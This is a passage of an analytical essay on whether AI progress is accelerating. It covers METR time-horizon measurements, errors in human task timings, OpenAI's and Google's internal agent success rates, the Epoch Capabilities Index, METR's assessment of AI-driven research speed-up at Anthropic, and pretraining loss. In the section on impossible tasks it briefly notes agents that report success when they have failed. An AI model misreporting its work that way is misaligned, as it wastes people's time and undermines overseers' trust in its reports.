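Adding longer tasks made the human times less reliable. People had timed six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original set, but only five of the 31 in TH1.1.

For tasks with several successful human attempts, METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, taken as the average of the successful times. For tasks with both an expert estimate and a measured time, 80% of estimates were within about a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore quite plausibly take four hours.

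Even if these errors are random, they can lengthen the measured horizons of the strongest models. Suppose many tasks take six hours and a few take 20. Some of the six-hour tasks will get estimates of 15 or 20 hours by chance, so many of the tasks with the longest estimates will actually be shorter. Solving these overestimated tasks makes a model's horizon look longer than it is. Weaker models are less affected because their horizons are in the middle of the range, where overestimates and underestimates roughly balance.

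METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, capping every task's length at eight hours, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

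If the larger correction is right, the doubling time between o3 and Opus 4.6 was about five months instead of 3.8. Leaving out the public tasks as well would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes and make the doubling time almost seven months, the same as the long-run trend. That combines two pessimistic adjustments, and the November 2026 estimate, which uses much longer tasks, makes such a slow pace unlikely. But it shows that errors at the top of the scale could easily create an apparent acceleration. TH2 moves the top to about 200 hours, so these errors should now be less of a problem for a 12-hour horizon and more of one for the longest horizons on the new set.

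ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the human times using the whole trend instead of its latest points, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Accounting for tasks that few people had attempted and tasks that nobody had completed widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

One person's time on a task typically differs from another's by a factor of 2.3, and a systematic error could shift the horizons by the same factor. If METR's baseliners all took 2.3 times as long as the experts someone has in mind, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long for comparison with those experts. That is a large error in an estimate of what a model can do today, but if horizons double every four months, it equals less than five months of progress.

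Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task takes them longer than five hours, so leaving such attempts out makes tasks look too short. METR omitted them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Even if the newest models gained 47% and the oldest 28%, that would add only a fifth of a doubling to the roughly 14 since GPT-2.

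These results don't conflict with METR's noise correction. An error in measuring the last one or two models hardly changes a doubling time fitted over several years, but it can greatly change an estimate of the recent pace, where a bend in the trend would appear.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias, which is that METR might have had stronger baseliners on harder tasks. Suppose the human times came from average engineers on the one-hour tasks and from people who work twice as fast on the 16-hour tasks. An average engineer would need 32 hours for those longer tasks, so METR would underestimate their length and understate the horizons of the newest models. The true trend would then be steeper than the chart shows. If the baseliners were stronger only on the longest tasks, the bias could hide real acceleration.

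This could happen even if METR assigned people to tasks at random, because METR averages only successful times, and the people who succeed on a hard task are likely to be better than those who fail. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. METR's baseliners for software tasks have more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity, so if the longest tasks are more often in those two fields, less experienced people may have timed them. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

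### Time horizons in other fields

If the trend came only from peculiarities of METR's own tasks, it should not appear in other tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared horizons on nine other benchmarks. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. The fastest rate multiplies the horizon by 28 every year, and the slowest by 1.6.

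The horizons also differ greatly between kinds of task. According to METR, they are fairly similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models process images poorly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A field where the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, or roughly two years at four months per doubling. That delay stays constant if both fields keep the same doubling time, but it grows every year if the weaker field doubles every seven months. Differences in doubling time therefore matter more for takeoff than differences in current horizon length, at least if AI has to be good at many kinds of work before it can take over research.

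Some of the doubling times may mean little, because in some fields a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. OpenAI had a similar result with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track how long it takes, but it did not predict whether a model would succeed.

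Horizons grow misleadingly fast when success depends only weakly on task length. In METR's formula, a model with horizon $h$ has odds of success $(h/t)^\beta$ on a task of length $t$, so a model that doubles the odds on every task multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/\beta}$. The horizon doubles if $\beta$ is 1, quadruples if it is 0.5, and becomes 16 times longer if it is 0.25. The same improvement can therefore produce very different doubling times on different benchmarks.

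Transformer's critique of the METR graph also argues that the nine benchmarks are not independent evidence, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are as unrealistic as METR's, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, another reader defended the trend, arguing that it rests on six years of data and on results from other benchmarks.

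Both have a point because they are defending different claims. Guessed times distort the estimated doubling time only if the guesses become increasingly too high or increasingly too low as tasks get longer, and nobody has shown that this happens in all nine benchmarks. Rapid exponential growth in many kinds of testable work is therefore well supported. But if companies tune their models for all nine benchmarks, agreement among the results is weak evidence about work that nobody tunes for. The comparison also fits a single doubling time to each benchmark, so it is little help in deciding whether doubling times are getting shorter.

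### Messy and hard-to-check work

Most work is less tidy than a benchmark task. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, so messiness seemed to lower the trend line without changing its slope.

However, even the messier tasks in the set were fairly tidy. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. A penalty that stays constant between two and five signs of messiness may not stay constant up to 15. METR also found that agents were substantially less successful when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

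The November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that are costlier or hard to verify. Doubling times were similar to those on the usual tasks, but success rates were lower, and the models showed weaker judgment when they could not get fast feedback. As with messiness, these difficulties seem to delay the trend rather than slow it.

Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

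Grades like these are hard to turn into a growth rate. A model could move from clearly below the bar to just above it through a large improvement or a small one, and two grades a year apart can't show whether improvement is speeding up. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The finding that doubling times are similar is therefore less certain for these tasks than for tasks that a program can score.

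Tasks that are hard to check may matter most for takeoff. AI research includes designing useful tests and choosing which question to study next. If models keep getting better at programming but remain poor at such choices, people will still have to make them, and the time-horizon trend on checkable tasks could bend upward without a matching increase in the speed of research.

### Training on tasks that programs can check

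Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can grade quickly, and METR's standard tasks must also be gradable this way. Kwa points out that AI companies can train on any task a program can grade. METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, which is hard.

Heavy training on checkable tasks could make the trend unrepresentative even if no company trains on METR's own tasks. Suppose this training makes horizons on checkable work double every four months, while horizons on other work still double every seven. After two years, the first will have grown 64-fold and the second about 11-fold. METR's chart would show a real speed-up in the kind of work it measures, but anyone who read it as a measure of AI ability in general would overestimate the growth by a factor of about six. If companies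 kept shifting more training toward checkable tasks, the measured line could even curve upward while progress elsewhere stayed steady.

Horizons grew exponentially for years before companies began training models heavily on long sequences of actions, so this training can't explain the whole trend, although it may explain the faster growth since 2024. Even on easily checked programming tasks, it had not brought the very large jump that ryan_greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025.

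Doubling times are similar for easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that training has sped up progress only on checkable work. If it had, the gap between the two kinds of task should have widened. But there is still little evidence on hard-to-verify tasks, and models may have learned to do them partly through skills that carry over from programming, which might help less with work that has little to do with code.

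According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what this gap means, and a single measurement does not show whether it is growing.

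## How AI agents do on real work inside AI companies

AI companies can check how often agents finish the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) has the most detailed figures so far. For tasks that take a human two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the share its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

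These tasks avoid one weakness of benchmarks because researchers gave them to agents as part of their work, not as tests. But OpenAI had much less control over its tasks than METR has over its own.

### How OpenAI times and judges the tasks

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers January to July. The tasks come from coding agent use across the research organization, including by people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

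The human times are therefore estimates, and they may be no more accurate than those of METR's experts, who were within about a factor of four on 80% of tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes a lot of open-ended research, where it is hard to tell whether an agent did well. The minimum of 50 sessions is also low, since a success rate of 46% over 50 sessions would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The actual session counts are probably much larger, though, at a company whose median researcher uses agents every day.

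The November rates, like METR's horizons, count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. They understate how useful agents are, because people often rescue a task that is going wrong. In the September report, OpenAI found that over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Agents may have succeeded more often because they had improved, because researchers had learned which tasks to give them, or both.

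The mix of tasks matters because success varies so much with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If these were the only two kinds of task and agents got no better at either, increasing the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% would still raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. Monitoring of runs was in fact one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

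OpenAI found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. If tasks within each time band also got harder, the success rates would understate how much agents improved. Running successive models on one fixed set of past tasks would show how much of the change in success rates came from better agents rather than better delegation.

### From success rates to horizons

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough estimate of time horizons on internal work. The estimate assumes that typical tasks take 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 in the shorter band and 0.15 in the longer one. The odds halved as task length doubled, so $\beta$ in METR's formula was about 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so $\beta$ was only about 0.66. The table gives the time horizons on the March and October curves.

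| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 3 months |

In OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, just outside METR's November interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. The two had doubled at almost the same rate in METR's 2025 data. With OpenAI's data, a reader's view of progress could depend heavily on which horizon they follow.

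Only two of the six horizons in the table are within the two-to-eight-hour range that the percentages cover. The 80% row is especially uncertain because it relies on extending the curve down to tasks of about 15 minutes.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, uses the 80% horizon to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He was already doubtful of a fast takeoff, and had given a skeptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). In his November essay on misleading charts, he divides several projected horizons by the horizons that OpenAI and Google found on internal work. Google's figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

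| Projected 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the benchmark scores of each company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted for the best model from any company on September 1: 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the rough estimate above, and nine minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal horizons, the companies' own models have converted benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

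Google's broader assessment also suggests that agents still depend heavily on people. Its safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

The conversion estimates horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, because METR has not published horizons for many recent models. Such a conversion generally fits a line relating the ECI score to the logarithm of the METR horizon for models that have both, then uses the line to estimate horizons for models that have only a score. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in hours for models that score well above those used to fit the line.

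### The conversion from benchmark scores

Naam considers three objections to the comparison. The first is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and there is good reason to worry about this. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about an hour. To reach 26.7 hours by September 1, the frontier would have needed 4.7 doublings in about seven months, or one every six weeks, which is faster than even the fastest rate in METR's November interval.

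At 3.6 months per doubling, one hour in February becomes a little under four hours by September, which is about 19 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. If the conversion is equally far off for the companies' own models, the ratios of 33 and 41 fall to about five and six. The four-hour estimate could easily be too low, because it starts from only one model's 80% horizon and METR later measured a much stronger model. Still, much of the gap may come from the conversion.

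The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't require ECI. A ratio above 100 is strong evidence that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do reliably by late 2026, but it isn't evidence against the slower growth that METR measured.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and on one repair a newcomer took about 16 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, its 12-minute tasks could count as much longer tasks on METR's scale. One repair isn't enough to establish a general conversion rate, but a factor of 16 would reduce a 33-fold gap to about twofold.

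### Anthropic's possible lead

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which would make data from OpenAI and Google weak evidence about the best agents. This applies to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work done by OpenAI's and Google's agents. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they use each company's own model. They are about four times smaller, so a difference between companies could explain two doublings of the larger gap but none of the smaller one.

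Anthropic's agents might also do better on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In Anthropic's index of its internal work, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by human working time. Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

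That is a large change in six months, but it can't be converted into a horizon. An agent that goes from completing 45% of a typical task to 55% has improved only modestly, yet it now completes "most" of the task. If many tasks pass that threshold at about the same time, the index will jump. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and for requiring METR to redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of research speed at the company.

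### Impossible tasks

The third objection concerns tasks that no agent could complete. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to run an experiment that depends on missing data. METR removes broken tasks from its set when it finds them, but ordinary work includes many such tasks.

A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If $\beta$ is 1, that halves the horizon, and having 15% impossible cuts it to a quarter. With 20% or more impossible, even a perfect agent has no meaningful 80% horizon.

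Impossible tasks can also hide growth. As agents improve, their success rate on short tasks levels off, while their success rate on longer tasks can keep rising. The fitted curve then flattens, as it did in OpenAI's data between March and October, and the 80% horizon barely moves. The next table repeats the earlier calculation after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both bands.

| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
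|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 6.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 38% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If 38% of the tasks are impossible, the curve is equally steep in March and October, and the doubling time is almost the same as METR's 3.6 months. That share seems high, and for training-run checks it can't exceed 21%, since agents succeeded on 79% of them. But even a share of 20% would remove most of the apparent stagnation at 80%, so this is the most serious objection to the claim that real work is falling further behind.

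Even if some of the tasks are impossible, the agents are no more useful to someone who can't tell in advance which ones. An agent that spends a day on an impossible task, or reports success when it has failed, wastes time. The objection affects what can be inferred about the agents' ability from their low success rate, but a company still has to deal with the failures.

### A lower level or slower growth

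If horizons on internal work are always shorter than benchmark horizons by the same factor, both double at the same rate, even if that rate increases. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach a given horizon on internal work about 18 months later than on benchmarks. The gap matters a great deal to anyone using agents today, but it would delay a takeoff by only those 18 months and is no evidence that the takeoff would be gradual.

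The delay is shorter if growth is accelerating. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take just under 15 months. Someone who expects superexponential growth can therefore accept Naam's full 33-fold gap and barely change their forecast.

A widening gap, by contrast, means that horizons on internal work are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and internal ones every five, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months. If the internal doubling time is instead 19 months, as the simple fit gives at 80%, the ratio doubles every four and a half months. Benchmark growth would then be a poor guide to how fast AI's ability to do research is growing, and horizons on real work might not accelerate even if METR's chart bends upward.

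Naam also makes this stronger claim, arguing that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If the slower growth continues, it is a much better argument for a gradual takeoff than the size of the gap. But the claim depends on four months of data at the 80% success rate, which impossible tasks distort most, and on a conversion that may exaggerate benchmark growth. At 50%, the difference in doubling times is small enough that a change in what researchers delegated could explain it.

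Even a clear difference in growth rates wouldn't show whether growth on real work is exponential or faster, because two exponentials with different doubling times also move steadily apart. Internal company records would have to cover enough time to measure whether the growth rate itself is changing.

### What a few months of company data can show

Seven months is far too short to tell exponential growth from faster growth. Suppose steady exponential growth in the time horizon raised OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46%. Halfway through, the rate would have been about 34%. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the halfway figure would have been about a third of a percentage point lower. A small change in the mix of tasks would hide that difference, and one strong model arriving late in the period could produce a much larger one.

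Company data can rule out more extreme possibilities. Agents at OpenAI did not stall in 2026, unless researchers' choices account for nearly all the improvement. They also did not become reliable at a full day's research work, since they still failed about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October.

Usage has grown much faster than success. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and in October the figure was $2,400. This fourfold rise in about two months is unlikely to last, since at that pace the figure would pass $9 million a day within a year. Agent running time also rose, from 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August to an average of 5.7 per researcher in October. Some of this growth comes from people learning to run several agents at once, and that part is weak evidence of how long a task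 each agent can finish.

What the agents contribute matters more for a feedback loop. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment. The Rundown AI reports that they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

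High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work by August, and OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Agents' success on delegated tasks could therefore keep rising quickly while research as a whole speeds up much less. Research could also speed up sharply while success rises slowly, if the few tasks that agents newly learn to do had been the bottlenecks.

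## Whether other measures of AI capability show acceleration

Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, and METR's estimates of those times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Two other kinds of measure don't use human times. Capability indices combine the results of many benchmarks into one score, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Progress on both has sped up at some point since 2024, but at different dates and by very different amounts.

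### ECI and the break in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, using only the scores. In its simplest form, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $p$, where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

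Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. The scores roughly match this. The best score rose from 109 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM) to 127 in April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), or about 8 points a year, and then to 154 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), or about 17 points a year.

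The size of the speed-up depends on the starting model, as it does with time horizons. Starting from GPT-3.5, which scored 119 in March 2022, gives a pace of only about 4 points a year before the break, which would make the speed-up fourfold. But the uncertainty range for GPT-3.5 is 104 to 122, so the early pace is a rough guess. The evidence that there was a break is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of speed-up.

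In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight shapes of growth, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted each shape to the scores of early models, checked the predictions against later models, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main test was the prediction error over the following six months.

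On the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which write out their reasoning before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This favors a trend break over a smooth curve only slightly, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure. The two-line model also had some advantage from hindsight, since Epoch AI already knew which models were reasoning models.

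WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single linear trend predicted its results best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under those limits. The result fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in the trend.

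### How the choice of scale changes the shape

The ECI formula closely resembles METR's success curve, in which the log-odds of success are $\beta(\log h - \log t)$. METR's curve uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Linear growth in ECI should therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, as dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*.

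GPT-5 scores 22 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, and its horizon on TH1.1 is 5.4 doublings longer, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. At that ratio, if ECI rose 17 points a year, the horizon would double about every three months, close to METR's 89 days for models since 2024. If ECI rose 8 points a year, the horizon would double every six months.

The next table applies this rule to an imaginary series of models that gain 15 ECI points a year. The last column assumes a $\beta$ of 1.

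| Year | ECI | 50% time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 5 minutes | 8% |
| 1 | 145 | 67 minutes | 53% |
| 2 | 160 | 15 hours | 94% |
| 3 | 175 | 203 hours | 99.5% |

For the same AI models, progress looks steady in the second column, explosive in the third and nearly finished in the fourth. ECI points are units derived from the statistical model, so going from 130 to 145 isn't necessarily as large an improvement as going from 145 to 160. Whether a gentle curve counts as acceleration therefore depends on the scale used to plot it.

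A sudden break doesn't depend on the scale in this way. Suppose a smooth formula $y = g(x)$ converts one measure into another. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

Just before and just after the break, $x$ is almost the same, so $g'(x)$ is too. The same number therefore multiplies both slopes, and their ratio does not change. If one measure really determines the other, the horizon's doubling time must halve on the day ECI starts rising twice as fast.

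So the choice of scale can't explain why one measure has a break and another does not. In Epoch AI's estimates, ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The estimates likely differ because of noise, especially with so few models, and because the two measures test somewhat different skills.

The two measures are also not fully independent evidence that something changed in 2024, because companies can train models for both kinds of test. dprkay also suspects that ECI tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If so, a steady rise in ECI would partly reflect how people design benchmarks, and the index could hide a real curve.

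### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

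METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the new pace at about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 or 3 times.

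Much of the gain came with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger class of models, so the gain might reflect a single jump rather than a faster pace. If Anthropic had progressed at 15 points a year and made one jump of 14 points, it would have gained the same 29 points over the year, but would gain only 15 the next year. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* warns that the jump may be temporary. It also says Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than Epoch AI's.

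Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the scores of public models alone, but not those of the unreleased models that METR included. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay replotted METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump together with a slope about 1.6 times steeper also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

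The time horizon has not clearly sped up this much. At four points per doubling, 29 points a year means a doubling every seven weeks, which is faster than even the fast end of METR's November interval (2.1 months). Four points may no longer correspond to one doubling for the strongest models, or AECI may overstate their gains. The horizon estimate may also lag because it averages over an earlier, slower period.

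### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that speeding up research by about this much would require a model with a six-month time horizon.

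METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted them. Researchers at Anthropic also disagreed with each other. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which was redacted.

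Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

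The 80% figure therefore deserves much less weight than the 1.9 figure. Outsiders can compare the growth in AECI with public benchmark scores, at least for released models, but they have almost no way to check how much of that growth AI caused. The evidence METR could publish on this is mixed. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

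### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has run since 2024, responded to METR's assessment with a simpler explanation. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by a factor of about two, when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The best score in the industry changed pace in 2024 because OpenAI overtook its competitors, and Anthropic has since caught up in the same way.

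Epoch AI's scores up to the end of 2025 support the claim about dates. OpenAI's models gained about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and about 17 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's models gained about 12 points a year both from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, so their trend had no break in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 then added six points in less than four months.

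If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's best score can start rising faster for a reason unrelated to feedback. Suppose one company's best model scores 150 and gains 10 points a year, while another's scores 140 and gains 20. The second company catches up after a year, and from then on the best score rises by 20 points a year instead of 10, although neither company has changed its pace. This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers, since the other developers had already sped up before October 2025.

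The start of Anthropic's acceleration is hard to attribute to AI agents. By Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, four months after the acceleration began. METR doubts that AI caused the late-2025 part of the acceleration. Agents mattered more by summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

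The simpler explanation also has problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so Anthropic had been using this kind of training for months before its scores began rising faster. The explanation therefore works only if the scale of the training changed in late 2025, and no public data confirm that. METR saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and still guessed that AI was the main cause of the current pace.

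Most plausibly, reinforcement learning or some other ordinary improvement started Anthropic's speed-up, and AI assistance has since added to it. dprkay's best guess is similar, with Anthropic moving about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reaching twice as fast only recently. A single change in training would have difficulty explaining a pace that keeps rising, but the estimate depends on a handful of internal models whose scores have wide error bars.

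Future scores should help separate the two explanations. If the speed-up came from a one-time change, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, or flatten once reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute. The 2025 discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that Grok 4 had almost reached that limit, and that the whole effect might bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The speed-up has lasted longer than that argument suggested. If AI is now the main cause, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, and so should those of other companies with comparable agents.

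Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if the speed-up did not come from AI, Anthropic's research must have become more productive for some other reason, unless hiring or experimental compute grew faster.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss is

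$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is $e^L$, which in this case is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up between fourfold and tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och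 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

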